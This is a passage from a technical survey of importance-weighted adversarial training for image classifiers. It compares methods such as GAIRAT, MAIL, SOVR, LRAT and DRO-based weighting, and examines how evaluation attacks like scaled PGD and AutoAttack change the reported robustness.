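The algorithm as printed doesn't rescale the weights, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret. VIR-AT gives every image a weight of 1 until epoch 76, when the weight of the first image in the table drops to 0.0072. That image's contribution to the parameter update then shrinks by a factor of about 140, at about the same time as a planned tenfold cut in the learning rate.

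VIR-TRADES has the opposite problem. Its weights in the table are nearly equal, but none can be lower than 1.6. The weights multiply a TRADES penalty that Fakorede and colleagues set to 5, so the effective penalty is at least 8 for every image. The unweighted TRADES models they compare against use penalties of 4 for the smaller network and 6 for the larger one. Part of any gain over TRADES could therefore come from the stronger penalty rather than from weighting images differently.

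Fakorede and colleagues were also concerned about differences between classes. Their formula doesn't refer to classes, but when they added up the weights by class, cats, the most vulnerable class, had the largest total. This weighting would help against an attacker who picks the weakest class.

### Transfer from student to teacher

Adversarial distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger robust network, the teacher, on altered images. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) found that a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a teacher with 73.7% accuracy produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%.

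They explain this by whether attacks transfer. Training uses images altered to fool the student. If such an image has little effect on the teacher, the teacher gives the correct class with near certainty, which tells the student hardly more than the original label does, and the student overfits. To test for this, let T be the teacher's output, x_S the image altered to fool the student and x_T the same image altered to fool the teacher. Lee and Chung call an image transferable if

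KL( T(x_S) ‖ T(x) ) ≥ KL( T(x_S) ‖ T(x_T) )

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In other words, the student's attack moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its output on the clean image. By this test, 98% of the training images were transferable with the weaker teacher and 20% with the stronger one.

Applying the test during training would require attacking the teacher as well, which takes a lot of compute. SAAD (sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation) instead uses the entropy of T(x_S) as the weight. This entropy, −Σ p_k · ln p_k over the classes, is 0 when the prediction is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, a teacher output of 0.99 and 0.01 gives a weight of 0.06, and an output of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.67.

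Lee and Chung offer a lower bound to connect entropy with transferability. Subtracting the right side of the test from the left gives a score that is at least

entropy of T(x_S) + ln m

where m is the smallest probability in T(x_T). They acknowledge that the bound can be empty for overconfident teachers, because m is then tiny, and call the weight a heuristic. In fact the bound can never show that the score is positive. With C classes, the entropy is at most ln C and m is at most 1/C, so the sum is at most zero. The case for entropy is therefore empirical. Transferable images did tend to have higher teacher entropy in their measurements.

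The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. SAAD adds its weights to IGDM, the strongest earlier distillation method in the comparison. The first three rows use teachers that had produced poor students with earlier methods.

| Dataset and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ineffective teacher | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-100, ineffective teacher | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
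| Tiny ImageNet, ineffective teacher | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |
| CIFAR-10, effective teacher | 46.46% | 52.55% | 52.69% |

The weights help when few attacks transfer and make almost no difference when most do, which fits the explanation. But SAAD also averages the student's parameters over the later part of training, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

Discarding the images that fail the test didn't help. In an experiment with the stronger teacher and an earlier distillation method, training on all 50,000 images gave 44.4%, training on only the 4,839 transferable ones gave 44.0%, and training on the rest gave 43.1%. Each transferable image therefore contributed far more than an average image, but the other images still contributed something.

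SAAD measures closeness to a boundary by the entropy of the teacher's prediction, which is highest when the teacher can't decide between classes and falls as it becomes more confident in either one. An image that the teacher gets confidently wrong therefore receives as little weight as one it gets confidently right. The weight also doesn't depend on the label. If a dog is mislabelled "cat" and the teacher is sure that it's a dog, SAAD gives the image almost no weight, whereas MAIL-AT would give it nearly the maximum.

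## Boundary weighting under stronger attacks

GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images that withstand fewer PGD steps, looked like a large improvement when it appeared. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reported 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a large network (WRN-32-10) on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by only about one point. These figures are medians over five runs, using the saved checkpoint from each run that did best against PGD. At the end of training, accuracy under PGD was 53.76% for GAIRAT and 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training.

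Stronger attacks reversed the result, with GAIRAT roughly 8 to 16 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Later schemes recovered the lost robustness, but weighting the ordinary adversarial loss still gained almost nothing under AutoAttack. Weighting the TRADES penalty helped more, though a stronger penalty may explain part of the gain.

### Rescaling the raw scores

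Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD under the same perturbation limit. Their only change was to multiply the network's raw scores by 10 while computing the gradients. This affects the search for an altered image but not the network's decisions.

The table shows accuracy at the end of training. The longer attack runs 40 steps from each of five random starts. The figures for unscaled attacks come from the GAIRAT paper.

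| Training | 20 steps, unscaled | 20 steps, scores × 10 | Longer attack, unscaled | Longer attack, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Hitaj and colleagues tried factors from 0.01 to 100. The attack worked best with a factor of 1 on the ordinary network and 10 on GAIRAT. Robustness should be judged by the lowest figure in each row, which puts GAIRAT nearly 3 points behind the ordinary network rather than 7 points ahead.

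### Why the scale matters

Let z_k be the raw score for class k, p_k the probability that the model computes from the scores, and y the correct class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, write out the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) with respect to the image. With the scores multiplied by a factor a, it can be rearranged as

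∇L = a · Σ p_k · (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and the probabilities come from the multiplied scores. Each bracket is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the correct one, and p_k sets how much that direction counts. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the a in front makes no difference. But a also changes the probabilities, and this matters in two ways.

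If the multiplied scores are far apart, the gradient rounds to zero, as in the opening section's example of gradient masking. This probably explains why multiplying the scores by 10 weakens the attack on the ordinary network.

The scaling factor also changes which wrong classes the attack pushes towards. Suppose a picture of a cat has raw scores of 1.0 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.5 for horse. Without scaling, dog gets exp(0.3) = 1.35 times as much weight as horse, so PGD pushes towards both. With a factor of 10, dog gets exp(3) = 20 times as much weight, and the attack concentrates on dog, the easiest class to reach. Only one wrong class has to overtake the correct one, so spreading a small perturbation over nine wrong classes wastes most of it.

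The change of direction is a more plausible explanation than the one Hitaj and colleagues give, which is that their attack restores gradients that had become too weak. Multiplying the scores of a correctly classified image pushes the probability of the correct class closer to 1, which makes vanishing gradients more likely. (When Croce and Hein revived a PGD attack by strengthening its gradients, they divided the scores.) The change of direction should matter most for networks whose raw scores are close together, and Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) found this to be true of GAIRAT in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*.

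Xu and colleagues found that PGD's success against a TRADES network also changes a lot when the factor goes from 0.001 to 1,000, so sensitivity to scale isn't a fault in itself. The warning sign of gradient masking is an attack that becomes much stronger at some factor other than 1, which means ordinary PGD missed adversarial examples.

The usual check for a weak attack is to run it for longer, but GAIRAT's accuracy hardly changed when PGD had more and finer steps. Fakorede and colleagues learned more by using Square, the gradient-free random search from AutoAttack, with 5,000 queries per image. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one who can only query it. This held for ordinary adversarial training, which had 54.45% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 60.12% under Square. But GAIRAT's accuracy was lower under Square (51.97%) than under PGD (57.09%).

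AutoAttack doesn't need to search for a good factor, because one of its two PGD versions maximizes

−(z_y − max z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The top also contains only the strongest wrong class, which keeps the attack from spreading its effort over all of them.

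### Training on one attack

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks, and argues that nobody can expect training on one attack to protect against every other. An appendix reports around 40% for both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which raises the highest wrong-class score relative to the correct one. It attributes this result to the mismatch between the training and test attacks.

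This would be a good answer if the new attacks rotated the images or changed them by more than the training limit. But every attack here searches the same small box around the same image. If the box contains an input that fools the network, the network isn't robust on that image, no matter which attack finds the input.

Ordinary adversarial training also uses only PGD, but its accuracy doesn't collapse under stronger attacks. In the five-run comparison by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training lost 4 points of accuracy between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, while GAIRAT lost 21. Later measurements don't support the appendix's figure for ordinary training under the CW attack. Three groups measured accuracies between 49.7% and 51.8% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, and between 39.9% and 45.8% for GAIRAT.

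The GAIRAT paper includes one good result under AutoAttack. With 500,000 extra training images, its method reached 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the same training without weights. But this version differs from GAIRAT because it alters every image twice, once with PGD and once with the CW attack, and weights the two penalties by w and 1 − w. Since these weights add up to 1, every image has the same total weight, so the result is not evidence for or against weighting images by their closeness to the boundary.

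### MAIL under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues tested their scheme, MAIL, which replaces step counts with probability margins, alongside GAIRAT and the unweighted methods. The table shows averages over five training runs, and the AutoAttack standard deviations are all below 0.6 points.

| Method | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, PGD | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
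| Ordinary (AT) | 48.91% | 44.90% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 33.35% | 58.74% | 40.30% |
| MAIL-AT | 55.25% | 44.22% | 58.86% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 53.68% | 50.60% | 57.40% | 53.90% |

The GAIRAT figure for ResNet-18 is 3 points lower than the 36.3% in the same paper's comparison of counts and margins. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but GAIRAT comes last with either figure.

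MAIL-AT beats ordinary training by 6.3 and 9.4 points under PGD, but is 0.7 and 1.4 points worse under AutoAttack. Replacing counts with margins therefore removed most of GAIRAT's deficit under AutoAttack without producing a gain. MAIL-TRADES, however, beats TRADES by 2.5 points on the small network and 0.5 on the large one.

The table doesn't show whether weights work better on the TRADES penalty than on the cross-entropy loss, because MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES also differ in other ways. MAIL-AT's weights are much steeper, with a slope of 10 instead of 2, and MAIL-TRADES keeps an unweighted clean loss, so every image continues to contribute to training.

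A gentle slope isn't enough by itself, though. Wang and colleagues used the same slope of 2 with MART, a relative of TRADES whose penalty already grows as the model's probability for the correct class falls, and accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 48.4% to 47.2%.

The gain over TRADES came with a drop in clean accuracy, from 84.00% to 81.84% on the small network and from 86.36% to 84.00% on the large one. Raising the penalty in plain TRADES also improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy. MAIL's weights average 1, but they still raise the total penalty if the images with the largest penalties get the largest weights, by the covariance argument used earlier for the attacker's risk. Some of the 2.5-point gain may therefore come from a stronger overall penalty.

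### Small margins and the one-vs-the-rest loss

Kanai and colleagues tried to explain the failures using the raw-score margin, the correct class's raw score minus the highest raw score among the wrong classes. If no attack within the perturbation limit can change any raw score by more than c, a clean image with a margin of at least 2c is safe from all such attacks. A robust network therefore needs large margins, or raw scores that change slowly as the image changes.

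With ordinary adversarial training, the altered training images formed two groups, one with margins near zero and one with margins well above zero. With GAIRAT and MAIL, the margins formed a single sharp peak near zero. The weights had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones, and the networks had become easier to attack around images that ordinary training protects.

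Raw-score margins depend partly on the scale of the scores, so small margins alone don't show that a network is less robust. Kanai and colleagues therefore also measured how fast the scores change with the image, and counted the images whose margins were too small relative to that rate. Most of the weighted methods had more such images than ordinary training, and methods with more of them generally had lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

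Their repair replaces cross-entropy on the hard images with the one-vs-the-rest loss,

ln(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ ln(1 + exp(z_k))

where the sum is again over the wrong classes. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores. The one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, so it falls only as the correct score rises above zero and every wrong score sinks below it.

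To compare the two losses, Kanai and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which gradient descent moves the raw scores of one image directly, starting from zero. With K classes, a weight of w on the loss and a long training time t, the margins are approximately

cross-entropy: ln(K · w · t)

one-vs-the-rest: 2 · ln(w · t)

With K = 10, w = 1 and t = 1,000, cross-entropy gives a margin of 9.2 and one-vs-the-rest gives 13.8. Multiplying the cross-entropy weight by 10 raises its margin only to 11.5. The weight only multiplies t, so a tenfold weight has the same effect as training on the image for ten times as long, and the margin grows logarithmically. As t grows, the one-vs-the-rest margin approaches twice the cross-entropy margin, whatever the weights are.

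The simplified problem has no attacks and lets each image's scores move independently, which a real network doesn't. But its predicted ratio was fairly close to the real one. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, one-vs-the-rest margins were 1.87 times as large as cross-entropy margins.

The full method, switching one-vs-the-rest (SOVR), ranks the images in each batch by margin. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the 40% with the smallest margins get the one-vs-the-rest loss multiplied by 0.4, and the others keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss. On random raw scores, the one-vs-the-rest loss was about four times as large as cross-entropy, so with the 0.4 factor, the switch multiplies an image's loss by roughly 1.6, which is very mild compared with GAIRAT's weights. Using the one-vs-the-rest loss on every image raised the margins further but made the network overfit.

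The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three training runs. The small network is a variant of ResNet-18 and the large one is a WRN-34-10. The results for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are from the small network. EWAT gives more weight to images on which the model's prediction has high entropy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
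|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AT) | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| EWAT | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |
| SOVR with TRADES | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 24.6% |

SOVR beats ordinary training on all four by 0.6 to 2.9 points, so treating hard images differently can help. It doesn't clearly beat TRADES alone, which doesn't rank images by difficulty and does better on SVHN. Adding SOVR to TRADES improves results by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

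MAIL scores 39.6% on the small network here, compared with 44.2% in its own paper. These runs apply MAIL's weights to the cross-entropy loss, so the result doesn't contradict the gains of MAIL-TRADES.

### Weights that depend on the attack

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, blamed the failures on a different mistake. GAIRAT decides which images are vulnerable by attacking them with PGD, but other images may be vulnerable to another attack. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by vulnerability to PGD and again by vulnerability to the CW attack, and the 10,000 most vulnerable images in one ranking differed substantially from those in the other. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the images a weight below 0.2, so it was neglecting many that were vulnerable to CW.

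A network trained with GAIRAT on the CW attack instead of PGD still did badly under CW. This counts against the view that GAIRAT fails only because the test attack is unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues concluded that step counts suit only PGD.

Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image with both PGD and CW and gives each altered version its own weight,

w = 2 · √(1 − V)

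V is the model's probability for the correct class in the PGD version and the probability margin in the CW version. If the two weights add up to less than 0.1, the clean image gets the difference as its weight, so no image drops out of training completely.

The paper describes LRAT as reweighting within each image's set of versions and not between images. But the formula also reweights between images to some extent, because an image's total weight still varies. If an image has a probability of 0.99 for the correct class and 0.01 for the strongest wrong class after both attacks, its two weights add up to about 0.5. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, the weights add up to 4.5. The hard image counts about nine times as much as the easy one, whereas GAIRAT can give one image 20,000 times the weight of another. LRAT could just as well be described as a much gentler weighting scheme with an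 additional attack.

On a ResNet-18, it improved accuracy under the two attacks used in training, from 51.16% to 53.01% for PGD and from 49.74% to 50.49% for CW. Under AutoAttack the gains vanished:

| Network and base method | Unweighted | GAIRAT weights | LRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 48.57% | 32.57% | 48.60% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 48.15% | 35.29% | 48.24% |
| WRN-32-10, TRADES | 52.14% | 37.82% | 52.17% |

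For a WRN-32-10 with ordinary training, LRAT did slightly worse than no weights, at 46.13% against 46.21%. The published GAIRAT figure for that case is probably a copying error, because it is identical to GAIRAT's CW figure, including the standard deviation.

The TRADES rows also show that weighting can make TRADES worse. GAIRAT's version weights the clean loss and drops 13 to 14 points, whereas MAIL's weights the penalty and improves.

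Gao and colleagues recommend a minimum weight for each image because removing theirs lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 47.8%. That evidence is weak, because the minimum of 0.1 only takes effect when the model gives the correct class a probability above roughly 0.9996 after both attacks. The reported repeats also seem to vary only the random start of the attack, so they don't measure how much two training runs would differ even with the same minimum.

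### VIR and the strength of the penalty

VIR, the scheme by Fakorede and colleagues that combines the clean image's vulnerability with the effect of the attack, gives the clearest contrast between weighting the ordinary loss and weighting the TRADES penalty. These are its results under AutoAttack, averaged over four runs:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary → VIR-AT | TRADES → VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|
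| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.92% → 48.21% | 48.32% → 51.03% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.90% → 51.94% | 53.09% → 54.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.75% → 24.73% | 24.83% → 26.25% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94% → 45.91% | 45.64% → 50.06% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% → 18.42% | 16.81% → 18.68% |

VIR-AT avoids the accuracy losses of GAIRAT and MAIL-AT. It also improves accuracy under 100-step PGD by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, but almost none of that gain remains under AutoAttack. VIR-TRADES gains between 1.4 and 4.4 points.

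However, VIR-TRADES also has a stronger penalty than the TRADES baseline, and tests of the weight's two parts suggest how much this matters. When Fakorede and colleagues weighted the penalty by the information loss alone, clean accuracy rose from 83.56% to 86.59% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.32% to 46.77%. A weaker penalty would have the same effects, and the information loss was only about 0.2 for two of the three example images in the previous section, which would reduce a penalty of 5 to about 1.

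Using vulnerability alone had the opposite effect, lowering clean accuracy to 77.95% and raising accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.95%, as expected from a stronger penalty.

The full weight did better than vulnerability alone on both measures, with 82.03% and 51.03%, so penalty strength can't be the only factor. On Tiny ImageNet, VIR-TRADES also raised clean accuracy by 2 points, which a stronger penalty normally wouldn't do. Running plain TRADES with an equally strong penalty would show how much of the gain comes from weighting.

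With the ordinary loss, weighting by vulnerability alone raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack, from 47.92% to 45.48%. This is a milder form of GAIRAT's problem. Combining vulnerability with the information loss and a minimum weight removed the harm, but accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than with no weights.

### Standings in 2026

Weighted methods now appear in comparisons mainly as older baselines. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with eleven earlier ones on a variant of ResNet-18. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

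| Method | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| RAAT# (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| Ordinary training with parameter averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| SOVR | 81.90% | 49.40% |
| EWAT | 82.80% | 48.20% |
| MAIL | 79.50% | 39.60% |
| GAIRAT | 78.70% | 37.70% |

Parameter averaging uses the average of a network's parameters from different points in training. Adding it to ordinary adversarial training is enough to beat SOVR and EWAT here.

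The rows for GAIRAT, MAIL, EWAT and SOVR repeat the figures of Kanai and colleagues, so they aren't new evidence. The table also leaves out the best weighted methods. MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES scored 50.60% and 51.03% in their own papers, on a very similar network, which would put them close to the top. But differences of half a point between papers mean little, because ordinary adversarial training scored between 44.9% and 48.6% across the five sets of ResNet-18 experiments in this section.

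RAAT# owes its lead to something other than importance weights. It builds on ReBAT, which uses parameter averaging, and makes two changes. First, it alters images near the boundary less than the rest. Second, it makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. A penalty then encourages the prediction on the blend to match the predictions on the two clean versions, blended in the same way.

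More data has a larger effect than any of these choices. With a million synthetic training images, Kanai and colleagues measured 59.3% under AutoAttack for ordinary adversarial training, 60.1% for TRADES and 60.9% for SOVR. Ordinary adversarial training without the extra images had reached 51.9% on a similar network, although the training recipe also differed. None of these comparisons includes the 75.28% model that leads RobustBench, so they can't show whether weights would help at that level.

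The design of RAAT# follows from an experiment that casts doubt on concentrating on the boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues defined boundary images as correctly classified images that an attack can make the network misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. They then trained networks while perturbing these images by only a tenth of the limit, or not at all. Robustness hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they did the same to the other correctly classified images.

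This fits the finding that GAIRAT and MAIL lose robustness around easy images, since a network seems to learn much of its robustness from the comfortable images. But the experiment changed the perturbations, not the weights. The networks were also trained throughout on misclassified images only in their clean form, and GAIRAT and MAIL give those images the most weight.

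## Weights obtained by optimization

Most of the weights so far come from formulas chosen for their shape. The alternative is to state what the weights should achieve and solve for them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), used earlier to construct a test attacker, can also produce training weights. In DRO, an opponent shifts weight between training examples to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, subject to either a penalty for departing from equal weights or a fixed limit on how far it can depart. The model then trains with these weights.

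### From an objective to a weight

Let L_i be the loss on the altered version of image i, and w_i its weight. With n images, the opponent's problem is

maximize Σ w_i · L_i − τ · Σ w_i · ln(n · w_i), subject to Σ w_i = 1

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights. It is 0 when every weight is 1/n and ln n when one image has all the weight. The number τ (tau) is the penalty per unit of divergence.

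At the maximum, moving a little weight from one image to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to w_i, which is L_i − τ · ln(n · w_i) − τ, must therefore be the same for every image. So ln w_i equals L_i/τ plus a constant, and because the weights sum to 1,

w_i = exp(L_i/τ) / Σ exp(L_j/τ)

Putting these weights back into the opponent's problem gives the objective for the model to minimize, a log-average of exponentials:

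τ · ln( (1/n) · Σ exp(L_i/τ) )

The earlier three-image example had losses of 0.11, 0.60 and 1.39. The table shows each image's share of the weight.

| Loss | Equal weights | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 33% | 16% | 0.0003% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 26% | 0.04% |
| 1.39 | 33% | 58% | 99.96% |
| Training objective | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.28 |

As τ grows, the objective approaches the plain average. As τ shrinks, it approaches the largest single loss.

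This derivation avoids two faults of the exponential margin weights. The weights sum to 1 by construction, so training can't lower the objective by shrinking all of them. The gradient is also just Σ w_i · ∇L_i, with no extra term from differentiating the weights, because changing them has no first-order effect on the objective at the opponent's maximum. The weights need negligible extra computation, since training calculates the losses anyway.

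### Unlimited weights

The exponential margin weight, exp(−α · margin), always lies between exp(−α) and exp(α). With the usual cross-entropy loss, the weight exp(L/τ) before normalization equals p^(−1/τ), where p is the model's probability for the correct class, so it grows without bound as p approaches 0.

Suppose that in a two-class problem, the model gives the labelled class a probability of p = 0.1 on one altered image and p = 0.001 on another. It gets both badly wrong. With α = 2, the second image has 1.5 times the margin weight of the first. With loss-based weights, it has 100 times the weight at τ = 1 and 10²⁰ times at τ = 0.1. If the second image is mislabelled, it can still receive almost all the weight in its batch.

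The margin weight can be derived in the same way. If the opponent maximizes the average of −margin with a penalty coefficient of 1/α, the solution is the normalized exp(−α · margin). But Zeng and colleagues apply this weight to the cross-entropy loss, so the opponent picks images to maximize a different quantity from the loss the model minimizes.

### What DRO guarantees

For any other set of weights v that sums to 1,

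Σ v_i · L_i ≤ objective + τ · (KL divergence of v from equal weights)

For example, the attacker who picks the three images 5%, 22% and 73% of the time has a divergence of 0.377. At τ = 1, the bound on this attacker's average loss is 0.837 + 0.377 = 1.214, and the actual average loss is 1.14. The bound holds for every way of picking among the training images, so we don't need to guess the attacker's exact rule. It doesn't cover new images or alterations that PGD failed to find.

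The worst-case guarantee also bounds the loss rather than the number of mistakes, and this difference matters a great deal in classification. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the opponent moves weight onto the mistakes, and the resulting error rate depends only on how many there are. With a KL budget of 0.1, an error rate of 50% under equal weights rises to 72%, and one of 45% rises to 67%. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that the model with fewer mistakes under equal weights also has fewer under the worst weights, unless those weights bring both models to 100% error.

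Their theorem concerns ordinary classification, but the argument also works if "mistake" means a successful attack. If an opponent can reweight images freely within a budget, models rank in the same order by worst-case robust accuracy as by uniform robust accuracy.

Hu, Niu and colleagues show that with cross-entropy, the loss used in practice, DRO amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. In the KL case with a fixed τ, the logarithm in the DRO objective doesn't affect which parameters minimize it, so minimizing the objective is the same as minimizing the average of p^(−1/τ), with every image counted equally. A steeper loss can change what a network learns, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments with linear models, DRO had a higher ordinary error than training without it on all eight datasets.

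They suggest restricting the opponent to one weight per group of examples. On a dataset of printed letters grouped by class, this lowered the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. DRO with one weight per example lowered the worst-case error only to 34.7%. Group weights suit an attacker who knows that a model is bad at cats but can't tell which cat pictures are vulnerable.

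### Choosing τ or a budget

One can set a budget ρ, the largest divergence that the opponent may use, instead of a penalty τ. A one-dimensional search then finds the τ at which the weights' divergence equals ρ. In the three-image example, a budget of 0.1 gives τ = 1.18 and shares of 18%, 28% and 54%.

An advantage of a budget is that the scale of the losses doesn't matter. If all three losses were ten times as large, the search would return τ = 11.8 and the same shares. If τ were fixed at 1 instead, the shares would change to those in the last column of the table, and one image would get nearly all the weight.

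Neither number comes from data about attackers. Hu, Niu and colleagues recommend using held-out data to choose a budget that balances ordinary error against sensitivity to the assumed shift. This is sensible, but it measures how much the protection raises ordinary error, not how selective real attackers are. The choice of divergence is also a judgement. Some divergences give exactly zero weight to examples whose loss is below a threshold, while KL always gives them some weight.

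The straightforward approach, described in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025), computes the weights within each batch. The difficulty is that an image's weight then depends on the other images in its batch. At τ = 0.1, the image with a loss of 1.39 gets almost all the weight in the three-image batch. If the batch also contained an image with p = 0.05, the first image would get about a ten-millionth of that image's weight.

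*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin et al., 2025) adds that a high loss early in training may only mean that the model hasn't learned the example yet. Its optimizer, ALSO, adjusts the weights gradually instead of jumping to the exact weights the opponent would choose. ALSO did better than uniform sampling and other DRO methods in a test of robust training, but the test weighted types of attack, such as image transformations, not individual images. It also used a small network on MNIST, so it adds little evidence here.

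### One objective for moving and picking

The repaired importance-weighting derivation separated the attacker's choice of images from its changes to them. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2023) combines both in a single distributionally robust optimization (DRO) problem. The attacker first shifts weight between the clean images, with a penalty measured by a divergence such as KL, and then moves each image, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves.

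If moving an image carries no penalty within the perturbation limit and is forbidden beyond it, the opponent's solution is to change each image to maximize its loss L, as PGD attempts to do, and then weight it by exp(L/τ). The method, ARMOR, also optimizes τ during training, with a term that ties it to the budget.

On CIFAR-10, adding ARMOR's weights to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 51.8% and left clean accuracy at 80.8%. A stronger TRADES penalty normally lowers clean accuracy, so this gain looks better than those of MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES, which a stronger penalty might partly explain. Adding the weights to MART raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.2% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. However, Birrell and Ebrahimi copied the TRADES and MART baselines from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them. Differences of this size between papers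 are common, as the spread of results for ordinary adversarial training showed.

Adding the weights to UDR, a form of adversarial training that replaces the hard perturbation limit with a penalty on distance, improved the result by only 0.2 points, from 48.4% to 48.6%. The researchers ran the UDR baseline themselves.

### Doubly robust training

Sow and colleagues use the KL weights in DONE, a method with two levels of optimization. The inner level attacks each image, and the outer level finds the worst-case weights and updates the network's parameters on the weighted loss.

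DONE differs from ordinary adversarial training in its weights and in its gradient, which accounts for how the best perturbation changes with the parameters. This requires the perturbation to change smoothly, but it does not when it is at the edge of the allowed range. Sow and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the attack that grows steeply near the edge and keeps the perturbation strictly inside.

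DONE keeps a running average of exp(L/τ) over recent batches and compares each image's value with that average, so one unusual batch has less influence on the weights.

Their convergence theorem says that after T parameter updates with K attack steps each, the average squared size of the gradient is at most of the order of

1/√T + (1 − αμ)^K

where α is the attack's step size and μ is a positive constant from the assumptions. Halving the first term takes four times as many updates, and the second shrinks by a constant factor with every attack step. So the method approaches a point where the objective stops changing, which need not be the best one. The analysis assumes that each attack has a single best perturbation, and in this version of the theorem the batch size grows in proportion to T. The experiments used batches of 128, and attacks on real networks give no such assurance. The theorem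 is about the optimizer in any case, and doesn't promise robustness.

The experiments start at τ = 10, where the weights are nearly equal, then lower it to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 at epoch 50 of 60. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The three versions of DONE run the attack with plain gradient steps (GD), the sign of the gradient (PGD), or the Adam optimizer.

| Method | Clean | PGD | PGD, weakest three classes | AutoAttack |
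|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AT) | 82.1% | 49.3% | 28.4% | 45.2% |
| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 37.5% | 41.1% |
| MAIL | 83.5% | 55.1% | 37.3% | 44.1% |
| DONE-GD | 82.9% | 57.7% | 40.1% | 45.6% |
| DONE-PGD | 81.7% | 58.7% | 40.3% | 44.4% |
| DONE-Adam | 82.3% | 58.5% | 40.4% | 44.2% |

DONE gains 8 to 9 points over ordinary training under PGD, and about 12 points on the weakest classes. Under AutoAttack, one version gains 0.4 points and the other two lose about one point. GAIRAT and MAIL show the same pattern, although DONE avoids GAIRAT's large loss.

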